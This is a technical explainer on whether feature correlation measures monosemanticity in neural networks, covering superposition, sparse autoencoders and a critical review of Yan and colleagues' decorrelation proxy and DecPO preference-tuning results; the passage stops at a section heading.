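# Feature correlation as a measure of monosemanticity

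## What monosemanticity is, and three quantities called feature correlation

A part of a neural network is monosemantic when it stands for one concept, such as "is in French", and polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers who study how language and image models work internally look for monosemantic parts because they can interpret them one at a time. Checking for monosemanticity is slow, so some researchers measure how correlated a model's "features" are and take low correlation as a sign of monosemanticity. The literature uses "feature correlation" for at least three quantities, which can have quite different values for the same network.

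### Units, concepts and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the input, such as an image or a token (a word or piece of a word), into a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each position in the list is a unit, and the number at that position is the unit's activation on that input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that it makes sense to ask what a single unit stands for only where something in the architecture singles the units out. Many layers do this by applying a non-linear function to each entry of their vector separately, and the units there are called neurons. Where no such function acts, as in a word embedding, one could apply a random invertible transformation to the vector and undo it in the next set of weights. Every unit would change, but the model would behave exactly as before.

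A concept is a property of the input that a person could recognise. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, the space that has one axis per unit. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of concept $j$ in that input, and $w_j$ is the concept direction. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the vector for the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If a concept direction lies along one axis, a single neuron represents the concept. More often, the direction has components along many axes.

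Different papers use "feature" to mean concepts, directions, units or activation vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it only for concepts.

### One concept or several

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That neuron is polysemantic, so knowing that it is active narrows down the text very little.

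Their best-known monosemantic unit responds to Arabic script. It is not a neuron of the model but a unit learned by a method described below. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share rises from 25% when the unit is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5, so even this hand-picked example is specific to Arabic script mainly at high activations. The unit also misses some Arabic, such as instances of the prefix "al-", where a different unit fires instead, but a unit can be monosemantic without responding to every instance of its concept.

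Whether a unit counts as monosemantic also depends on how finely one divides concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that fires on cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" and polysemantic if the concepts are species. Researchers do not agree on the criterion for monosemanticity, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five in current use.

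Researchers can score monosemanticity exactly when they generate the data themselves, because they know every concept in it. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) switches on each concept alone, records how strongly a neuron responds, and divides the largest response by the sum of all the positive ones. A neuron that responds to one concept scores 1, and one that responds equally to four concepts scores 0.25. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic above 0.999, a cut-off it describes as arbitrary. Nobody can compute this score for a real language model, because nobody has the full list of its concepts.

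### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than $m$ concepts in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it by training a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more concepts, with overlapping directions, when they were rare.

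The cost is interference. Suppose one reads concept $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation vector with $w_i$. Under the linear hypothesis the reading is

$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 \rho_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,\rho_j$$

The term with $\rho_i$ is the signal. The sum is interference from the other concepts present in the input, each of which contributes to the reading in proportion to its overlap with $w_i$. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so the interference is usually small, and a non-linear function that sets small values to zero can remove much of it.

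When a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concept directions cannot each have their own axis, so some neurons carry pieces of several concepts. Superposition is thus one explanation of polysemantic neurons. The terms differ in that polysemanticity concerns what a unit responds to, while superposition concerns how directions lie in a space.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, computes a much longer list of numbers $a$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

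$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $a$ are the activations of the SAE's units, called latents. The Arabic-script unit is one of them. Each latent has a decoder direction, the column of $W_{dec}$ that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training lowers the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while limiting the number of active latents, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest activations. The average number of latents active on an input is the SAE's L0. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and the SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents for the model's 512 neurons. Researchers hope that each decoder direction matches one concept direction, so that each latent is monosemantic.

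### Why researchers want a proxy

To check a unit directly, someone has to collect inputs that activate it and decide whether they share a concept. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. One of them scored units without knowing whether each was a latent or a neuron. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest examples. The work was slow, so he scored only 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons.

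Language models can do the reading instead. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues have a model read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and write an explanation of the latent. A model then uses the explanation to predict which of about 100 further excerpts activate the latent. They estimate that the explanations cost 200 dollars per million latents. Scoring costs more, from 588 dollars per 100,000 latents when a cheap model judges whole excerpts to about 219,000 dollars when an expensive one predicts activations token by token. An embedding method costs about 50 dollars, but its scores agreed much less well with human ratings. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, reduces the work by scoring each explanation on only 14 excerpts.

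Specialised models can cost more to check. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates a cost of roughly 420 dollars for 2,048 latents, or about 20 cents each, for an SAE trained on Boltz-1, a model of protein structure. That is affordable once, but it becomes a burden for anyone who wants to compare many layers and many models, or to follow one model through training.

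A written judgement about a unit also can't serve as a training objective, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the network's weights change. A correlation meets this requirement, and a computer can calculate it from a batch of activations in one matrix multiplication. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for wanting a proxy: labour and the lack of a training objective.

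*MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) partly supplies the missing training objective for monosemanticity. It trains SAEs for image models on a score that rewards a latent when the images that activate it resemble one another, as measured by a separate, fixed image encoder. The original form of the score compared every pair of images, but *MonoLoss* computes it exactly in one pass through the data, which adds about 4% to training time. The method still depends on the encoder's measure of similarity, and it covers only images. For text, the paper cites a single comparable loss.

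### Three quantities on one table

An example layer has two units, A and B, and two concepts. Both units have an activation of 1 when neither concept is present. The concept "is in French" adds 2 to unit A and nothing to unit B, while "is about cooking" adds 1 to each. Four inputs cover the possible combinations of the two concepts.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 4 | 2 |
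| French weather report | 3 | 1 |
| English recipe | 2 | 2 |
| English weather report | 1 | 1 |

Write $a_{ni}$ for the activation of unit $i$ on input $n$, and $\bar{a}_i$ for the average activation of unit $i$ over all inputs.

Unit correlation compares the columns of the table. It measures how far two units rise and fall together across inputs, usually with the Pearson coefficient:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n (a_{ni} - \bar{a}_i)(a_{nj} - \bar{a}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_{ni} - \bar{a}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (a_{nj} - \bar{a}_j)^2}}$$

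Unit A averages 2.5 and unit B averages 1.5. The products of their deviations add up to 1, and their squared deviations add up to 5 for A and 1 for B. The unit correlation is therefore $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

Input similarity compares the rows. It is the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors of two inputs:

$$s_{nm} = \frac{\sum_i a_{ni}\, a_{mi}}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_{ni}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_{mi}^2}}$$

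For the French recipe (4, 2) and the French weather report (3, 1), this gives 14 divided by $\sqrt{20}\sqrt{10}$, or 0.99. The English recipe and the English weather report have a cosine of exactly 1, because (2, 2) and (1, 1) point the same way and the cosine doesn't depend on length. The average over all six pairs of inputs is 0.95.

Direction overlap compares weight vectors and uses no inputs at all. For two concept directions, or two decoder directions of an SAE, it is the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ or the cosine

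$$o_{ij} = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

In the example, the direction for "is in French" is (2, 0) and the direction for "is about cooking" is (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 and their cosine is 0.71.

Published work usually condenses many overlaps into one figure. Elhage and colleagues use $\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2$, where the hat means that the vector has been scaled to length 1. This measures how strongly all other concepts together project onto direction $i$. It comes to 1 for French and 2 for cooking, and the two values differ because the formula rescales only one vector of each pair. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over every pair of an SAE's $h$ decoder directions:

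$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |o_{ij}|$$

The three quantities also change differently when the data changes. Without the English weather report, the unit correlation drops from 0.45 to exactly 0. The average input similarity changes only slightly, to 0.94, and the direction overlap stays at 0.71 because the weights are the same. A paper that reports "feature correlation" without a formula could be reporting any of the three, and Yan and colleagues use a version of each.

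### Centred and uncentred versions

The Pearson coefficient is centred: it subtracts each unit's average before it compares anything. Without that step, the same formula gives the cosine between the two columns. For units A and B the uncentred value is 16 divided by $\sqrt{30}\sqrt{10}$, or 0.92, about twice the centred one. The uncentred version counts the units' averages as agreement, as one can see by writing it in terms of the covariance, the averages $\mu$ and the standard deviations $\sigma$:

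$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(i,j) + \mu_i \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}}$$

Two units with no covariance at all still get a positive cosine if both have positive averages.

For two units that are either on (1) or off (0), an uncentred score of zero therefore means that they are never on together, while a centred score of zero means that they are on together exactly as often as expected by chance. The gap between the two scores depends on how often the units fire. If two independent units are each on for half of all inputs, the centred score is 0 and the uncentred score is 0.5. If each is on for one input in a thousand, the uncentred score is 0.001. The choice of score matters a great deal for neurons that are active much of the time, but hardly matters when comparing most SAE latents over a whole dataset, because they fire rarely.

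Input similarity can be centred too, by subtracting the average activation vector from every row. In the example, that vector is (2.5, 1.5), and all four rows point in roughly the same direction as it does.

| Quantity | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Unit correlation | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Input similarity, average over pairs | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Direction overlap (cosine) | 0.71 | not usual |

Researchers use both versions, sometimes in the same paper. Bricken and colleagues match latents between two separately trained models by Pearson correlation over about 41 million tokens. To find families of related latents, they use an uncentred cosine, which they compute only on tokens where one of the two latents fires.

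### What a valid proxy needs

Anyone who claims that feature correlation measures monosemanticity has to specify which of these quantities they mean and whether it is centred. The claim can then be true in three senses, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Low correlation might be sufficient for monosemanticity, meaning that whenever correlation is low, each unit stands for one concept. Anyone who wants to certify a layer as monosemantic without reading examples needs this to be true. One clear case of uncorrelated but polysemantic units would refute it as a general rule.

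Low correlation might instead be necessary for monosemanticity, in which case high correlation would prove that some units are not monosemantic. If it is not necessary, high correlation may only reflect concepts that tend to occur together. A decorrelation penalty, a term in the training loss that pushes correlation towards zero, would then also penalize units that are already monosemantic.

The weakest sense is practical and requires only that correlation generally fall as monosemanticity rises, from one layer to the next or during training, with exceptions allowed in both directions. That would be enough to compare models or steer a training run. Derivations cannot settle whether this trend holds in real networks, so testing it requires experiments that measure monosemanticity without relying on correlation between features.

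## The case that uncorrelated features are monosemantic

The main argument for using feature correlation as a measure of monosemanticity comes from Yan and colleagues, who presented it at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2024. They wanted to know whether training should encourage or suppress monosemantic neurons.

### Do monosemantic neurons help a model?

*Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) restates the view that Yan and colleagues opposed. Wang's group first put it forward in December 2023. Monosemantic neurons seem to become scarcer as language models grow, and the group proposed that this decline is a key reason larger models perform better. If so, suppressing monosemantic neurons in a small model should improve it. The group's original method did this while fine-tuning models of at most 88 million parameters. In each layer, it ranked the neurons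 by a monosemanticity score and inhibited no more than the top 100. The group suspects that monosemantic neurons support rote memory and polysemantic ones support reasoning.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found neurons that respond almost only to French text. Fixing one of these neurons at zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

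This comparison is weak evidence that large models are less monosemantic. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and removing one neuron had an effect 40 times smaller. We would expect roughly that difference if the larger model spread its processing of French over more neurons, however monosemantic each of them was. Gurnee and colleagues also found that larger models, on average, represent a concept with fewer neurons. Some concepts had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while other neurons seemed to split into several more specific ones.

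### Two earlier proxies

The dispute also depended on how to measure monosemanticity. Gurnee and colleagues had proposed a sign of superposition that one can compute from a model's weights alone. For each neuron, they multiply the length of its input weight vector by its bias, the constant that the neuron adds before applying its non-linear function.

A simplified version of their reasoning goes as follows. Suppose that a layer has to tell apart $n$ concepts, only one of which is present at a time, and that their directions are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle. The angle between neighbours is then $2\pi/n$. A neuron reads one concept with a weight vector of length $\|W\|$ along that concept's direction and a bias $b$. It should output 1 for its own concept and 0 for the concepts next to it:

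$$\|W\| + b = 1, \qquad \|W\|\cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$$

Solving these gives

$$\|W\| = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = \frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

With six concepts, the weight vector has length 2 and the bias is −1. With twelve, the length is about 7.5 and the bias is about −6.5, because neighbouring concepts are so close that the neuron needs large weights to separate them and a strongly negative bias to avoid responding to the wrong ones. The product of length and bias falls from −2 to about −48, so a strongly negative product suggests that many concepts share the space. Yan and colleagues give the second expression as the product, but under this scaling it is the bias alone. The difference hardly matters for their purpose, because both fall as $n$ grows.

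Gurnee and colleagues computed the product for every neuron in the models' MLP layers, the layers that contain a language model's neurons. By this measure, the first quarter of these layers had much more superposition than the rest. They also found separate evidence for this by looking at what early neurons respond to. They searched for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security" and found many that seemed to do so almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many different unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase tested. So in the early layers, the weight proxy agreed with direct inspection, at least for the neurons they examined.

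Yan and colleagues used the same proxy to test whether monosemanticity falls as models grow, and found no consistent trend. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model appeared more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, as the opposing view predicts, but the 1-billion model appeared less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. They then computed the product for GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models, and for the similar GPT-Neo. GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) and XL (1.5 billion) appeared more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium (355 million), while GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) appeared less monosemantic than all three.

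They concluded that comparisons between models are unreliable because models differ in training data and training methods as well as size. This explanation is reasonable for GPT-Neo but less so for Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, although the models also differ in number of layers and other design details. The proxy could also rise between two neighbouring sizes and still trend downward over the whole range. The results show that the proxy does not fall steadily with size, but they do not show that monosemanticity and size are unrelated.

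The second proxy is the score that Wang and colleagues use to choose which neurons to suppress. It measures how far a neuron's activation $z$ on an input lies from its average $\bar{z}$, relative to its variance $S^2$:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

The idea is that a monosemantic neuron stays near its usual value on most inputs and departs from it sharply when its concept appears. If a neuron is on (1) for a share $p$ of inputs and off (0) otherwise, its score when on is $(1-p)/p$. In a dataset with nine equally common languages, a neuron that fires only on French scores 8, and one that fires on both French and German scores 3.5. The score therefore falls when a neuron responds to a second, equally common concept, but it depends only on how rarely the neuron fires. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs scores 99 even if half of those are French names and half are HTTP requests,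 while a neuron that responds to a single concept found in 10% of inputs scores only 9.

Wang and colleagues accept, citing Yan and colleagues, that their score had lacked experimental support, and in 2025 they tested it on six Pythia models. They identified the ten most monosemantic neurons in each model using sparse probing, a method from Gurnee and colleagues that looks for neurons whose activations predict a label, such as the language of a text. These neurons scored far higher on inputs with their own label than on other inputs. They also scored higher than ten randomly chosen neurons, each scored on the label that suited it best.

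They then took 1,000 random neurons per model and found that monosemanticity declined from the 70-million-parameter model to the 6.9-billion one. One of their two measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a neuron's scores on its best label and its scores on all inputs. A more specific neuron can score lower on this measure even if it is just as monosemantic. If nine languages are equally common, the gap is 0.89 for a neuron that fires on all French texts and nothing else. If a tenth of the French texts are recipes, the gap is only 0.09 for a neuron that fires only on French recipes. Larger models seem to have more of these specific neurons, so part of the decline could reflect splitting. But the other measure, a neuron's average score on its best label, is about as high for the recipe neuron as for the French one, and it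 also declined with size.

The claim that monosemanticity falls with scale therefore has better support now than in 2024, but published results still conflict on whether suppressing monosemanticity improves a model. Wang and colleagues report success with suppression during the initial training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Beyond Interpretability*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, instead reports that monosemantic features improved performance on several tasks that test robustness.

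### From overlapping directions to correlated activations

Comparisons between models had given no clear answer, so Yan and colleagues proposed a new proxy for monosemanticity to study changes within one model. They use "feature" to mean a model's activations and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds only to inputs that share one concept. They also assume that each possible input represents exactly one concept.

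These definitions give some reason to expect a link between monosemanticity and correlation. If every input has exactly one concept, two monosemantic neurons that stand for different concepts never respond to the same input. The product of their activations is zero on every input, so their uncentred correlation is also zero. Yan and colleagues do not make this argument, and it depends heavily on the assumption that concepts never occur together. A French recipe, for example, would violate that assumption because it combines two concepts.

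Their own argument starts from superposition, which Elhage and colleagues measured by how much the concept directions overlap. In the form that Yan and colleagues quote, the measure for concept $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weight vectors that represent concepts $i$ and $j$. For the directions (2, 0) for French and (1, 1) for cooking in the earlier example, the dot product is 2 and the measure is 4 for both concepts. (The values of 1 and 2 given earlier come from the original version, which first scales one of the two vectors to length 1.) If one arranges the vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, the dot products are the off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$. When all the directions are perpendicular, these entries are zero, and $W^\top W$ equals a diagonal matrix $D$. Yan and colleagues take this to be the case in which the neurons are monosemantic.

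Weights are awkward to use in a large language model, because nobody knows which weight vectors correspond to which concepts. Activations are easy to record. The next step is therefore to move from weights to activations, which Yan and colleagues do for a linear model, $Z = WX$. Here $X$ holds the inputs and $Z$ the resulting activations. They name two assumptions, both of which they take over from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues: the model is linear, and the concepts are independent of one another. In the algebra, the second becomes $X^\top X = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then write

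$$Z^\top Z = X^\top W^\top W X = D$$

So if the concept directions don't overlap, the matrix of products between activations is diagonal as well. Yan and colleagues conclude that a diagonal $Z^\top Z$ marks monosemantic neurons, and that the correlation between a real model's activations measures how far the model is from this state. The derivation has gaps. For example, the last equality does not hold for every $X$ that meets the condition, and perpendicular directions need not lie along the axes of single neurons.

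The intuition behind the claim that uncorrelated features are monosemantic is easier to defend than the algebra. When concepts are independent, two units that share a concept tend to rise and fall together, and separating the concepts removes that source of correlation. In the earlier example, the concept "is about cooking" added 1 to both units, which made unit A polysemantic and gave the two units a correlation of 0.45. If cooking added 1 to unit B alone, unit A would be 3, 3, 1 and 1 over the same four inputs, and unit B would be 2, 1, 2 and 1. Each unit would then stand for one concept, and their correlation would be zero.

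Yan and colleagues also point out that highly correlated activations are common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of several vectors, which tends to make the tokens' vectors more alike. They connect this correlation with interference, since activations that mix many overlapping directions will be correlated.

### Preference tuning and the two proxies

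The first experiments ask what happens to each proxy when a model goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on human preferences. The training data consist of prompts $x$ with two answers each, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

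where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model thus learns to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Comparing a model before and after DPO avoids the problem with comparisons across sizes, because the architecture and the original training data stay the same.

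Yan and colleagues ran DPO on three GPT-2 models and computed the weight proxy before and after. They used only 100 dimensions of the input weights, because DPO hardly changes most parameters. In all three models, the proxy moved towards greater monosemanticity in the earlier layers and declined in the later ones. They attribute the decline to the more complex and polysemantic information that a model needs close to its output. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

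Yan and colleagues also cite as support a study by Lee and colleagues on DPO and toxic text, which identified a few MLP dimensions associated with toxicity. Subtracting these dimensions made the output of a DPO-trained model much less toxic but had a far smaller effect on the standard model. Yan and colleagues infer that DPO makes certain dimensions more responsive to specific concepts. The study links these dimensions to a recognisable concept, but it doesn't show what else they respond to.

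The weight proxy requires a bias, which the MLP layers of Meta's Llama models lack, so Yan and colleagues used their new proxy, feature decorrelation, for Llama-2-7b. They define it as 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs, so it reflects how similar activations are across inputs rather than how correlated units are. For each of three datasets, they trained the model with DPO and recorded the activations of the original and trained models on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from that dataset. Feature decorrelation rose clearly after DPO and dropped in the later layers. Because the weight proxy had behaved similarly in GPT-2, they consider the new proxy empirically validated.

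Their case depends heavily on that comparison, which is indirect. They report the weight proxy for GPT-2 and feature decorrelation for Llama, so the agreement is only a similarity between curves from different model families. Both measures could have been computed for each layer of GPT-2, which has biases, to see whether they rise and fall together. Preference tuning changes many things about a model at once, so both measures could change after it without capturing the same property.

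In Yan and colleagues' data for Llama, a unit can have a large value while contributing almost nothing to the rest of the network. In each of the model's MLP layers, two linear maps act on the same vector. The output of one passes through a non-linear function and becomes a gate, which multiplies the output of the other, unit by unit. Yan and colleagues record the second output before this multiplication, on the grounds that the gate only rescales it. But the gate varies across units and inputs, and it can be close to zero.

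### Training against correlation

If low correlation indicates monosemanticity, and DPO lowers correlation while improving a model's behaviour, then pushing correlation down further might improve both. Yan and colleagues test this by adding a decorrelation penalty to the DPO objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{dec} = \|zz^\top - I\|_F^2$$

Here $z$ holds the normalised activations, so the diagonal entries of $zz^\top$ are 1 and the other entries are cosines. The notation $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For the two units in the original four-input example, whose uncentred correlation is 0.92, the penalty would be about 1.7. It is zero only when every pair has a cosine of zero. Researchers already used penalties of this kind in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, to stop its dimensions from all encoding the same information.

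They multiply the penalty by 0.0001, apply it in a single layer of the model, and call the method Decorrelated Policy Optimization (DecPO). The small weight doesn't by itself make the penalty negligible, because the number of pairs summed grows with the square of the number of rows in $z$.

When Llama-2-7b was trained on the toxicity dataset, both DPO and DecPO quickly raised feature decorrelation above the original model's level. Decorrelation then fell as training continued, which Yan and colleagues interpret as overfitting, meaning that the model adapts too closely to its training examples. The fall was smaller with DecPO, and the gap between the methods was widest late in training. This confirms that DecPO's penalty reduces correlation, which it targets directly. The later fall also qualifies the earlier claim that DPO increases monosemanticity, because whether it does so by this proxy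 depends on when training stops.

The penalty's effects on quantities it does not target are more informative. Yan and colleagues looked for greater activation sparsity, meaning that fewer dimensions respond strongly to a given input. They measured it by the variance across the dimensions of the activation vector after the MLP. DecPO produced larger variances than DPO in the deeper layers of both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b-instruct, and the relative increase was greater in Llama-2.

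Variance is an unreliable sign of sparsity, though. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) has one active dimension and a variance of 3, while (6, 2, 6, 2) has four active dimensions and a variance of 4. Doubling every activation also quadruples the variance without changing which dimensions are active. Higher variance could therefore mean that fewer dimensions are active or that the activations are larger. Counting the dimensions above a threshold, or dividing each vector by its length before computing the variance, would help distinguish the two.

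Yan and colleagues also tried to interpret the model's most prominent dimensions by projecting them onto the vocabulary. They used the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into next-token scores, which gives a list of the tokens each dimension promotes. After DecPO training on the toxicity dataset, the lists for the first layers consisted of word fragments without clear meaning. By layer 24 the lists included stems such as "polit", "sex" and "phys", and in layer 32 they included "killed", "destroyed", "attacked" and "injured". After training on a dataset about reframing negative thoughts, the layer-32 list contained mostly emotional words, including "grateful", "angry", "proud" and "terrible".

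This is the closest the paper comes to examining what individual dimensions represent. The lists in the last layer are easy to read, and their themes match the training data. But Yan and colleagues show them only for models trained with DecPO, so one can't tell whether the penalty made them clearer than they would be after ordinary DPO or before any preference training. The improvement from early to late layers might also have little to do with monosemanticity, because the projection uses a matrix designed for the model's final vector and so suits dimensions near the end of the network. Moreover, the tokens a dimension promotes are evidence about its output, but the paper defines monosemanticity by the inputs a neuron responds to.

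### Alignment scores

The remaining experiments test whether DecPO makes models behave better. For this, Yan and colleagues use three datasets:

- **Toxicity** has 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text for training. For testing, the model has to continue toxic prompts from a more difficult collection, because every model already scored above 95% on the original task.
- **Cognition Reframing** describes situations, each with a positive and a negative thought, and the model should produce the positive one.
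- **Sycophancy** gives a user's profile and two possible answers. The training data reward the reasonable answer that does not match the user's views.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged each output with a yes or no. The comparison includes prompting without any training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and SimDPO, a variant that scores answers by their average log probability per token. It also includes DPO with an L1 penalty, which pushes the sum of the absolute activations down and is a common way of making them sparse. The October 2024 preprint by Yan and colleagues gives these percentages, where higher is better:

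| Model | Dataset | Prompting | SFT | DPO | SimDPO | L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Toxicity | 16.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | Reframing | 13.3 | 31.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | Sycophancy | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Toxicity | 18.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Reframing | 66.7 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
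| Llama-2-7b-chat | Sycophancy | 44.4 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Toxicity | 38.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Reframing | 81.0 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Sycophancy | 2.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beats DPO in all nine settings, by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The largest gains are 12 and 13 points, on toxicity with the two Llama-2 models. The average gain for Llama-3 is 3.8 points. DecPO also has the best score of any method in eight settings. The exception is toxicity with Llama-3, where the L1 penalty scores 58.0 and DecPO scores 57.0. The preprint's text nevertheless states that L1 is inferior in every setting.

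A one-point difference means little because the table has no error margins and some of the test sets may be very small. Fifteen of the eighteen sycophancy scores are multiples of 1/45, as they would be if the test had 45 questions. If so, the Llama-3 scores of 17.8 and 13.3 correspond to eight and six questions. The consistent direction across nine settings is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

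The toxicity scores also depend on how GPT-3.5 judged the answers. An answer passed only if it was non-toxic and continued the given text. The chat models often apologized and declined, which counted as a failure. This helps explain why the base Llama-2 model did better than its chat version on this dataset, even though developers train chat versions to avoid harmful output.

Yan and colleagues attribute DecPO's advantage to a known weakness of DPO. If one answer always beats the other in the training data, DPO keeps lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' implied rewards without limit. With few examples, a model can do this by relying on superficial cues. They argue that a decorrelation penalty reduces overfitting by forcing the model to use more varied features. They found that DecPO gave Llama-2-7b a wider reward gap than DPO on both training and evaluation data.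 The wider gap on evaluation data fits their explanation, since it suggests that the model learned something that carries over to new examples. The wider gap on training data is harder to reconcile with the idea that the penalty works by restraining the gap's growth.

The choice of layer also made a large difference. The penalty worked best in the middle layers for toxicity and in very early layers for cognition reframing. Yan and colleagues suggest that the layers differ in how monosemantic they are, and that a constraint on an early layer also affects the later ones. Choosing the layer gives DecPO a setting to tune that plain DPO lacks, which could account for some of its advantage.

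The penalty could have produced these results without making any neuron more monosemantic. Many regularisation penalties reduce overfitting when data are scarce, and the L1 penalty, which does not target correlation, also beat DPO in five of the nine settings. The alignment scores are a reason to use DecPO, but they support encouraging monosemanticity only if one already accepts that low correlation measures it.

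### The missing count of concepts

The empirical evidence for the proxy is thus that feature decorrelation changes in the same direction as other indirect measures, and that alignment scores improve. Yan and colleagues did not count how many concepts any neuron responds to, before or after training. They could have done so for a sample of neurons with Gurnee and colleagues' labelled datasets, which cover over 100 concepts, including languages, programming languages and parts of speech. Wang and colleagues later used some of these datasets to check their own score. Counting labelled concepts would not have been conclusive, because a neuron may also respond to rare concepts that no label covers, but it would have tested the proxy against a more direct measure of monosemanticity.

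Yan and colleagues describe much of their analysis as ad hoc and say that drawing conclusions from it takes considerable effort. They also note that their models came from the Llama family and that they trained them on limited data. The point about Llama applies only to the DecPO experiments, since the earlier ones also used GPT-2. Their largest model, Llama-3-8b, was by their account more than ten times smaller than the leading models of 2024, and they caution that larger models may behave in ways their experiments miss.

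## The narrower case: overlap between decoder directions as a warning sign

Yan and colleagues proposed correlation as a general measure of monosemanticity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a smaller claim that is easier to test. They measure the overlap between the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and use it to detect one fault, which appears when the SAE has too few active latents per input. They also tried the measure on artificial data, where they knew every concept direction and could check the result.

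### Why too few active latents lead to mixed concepts

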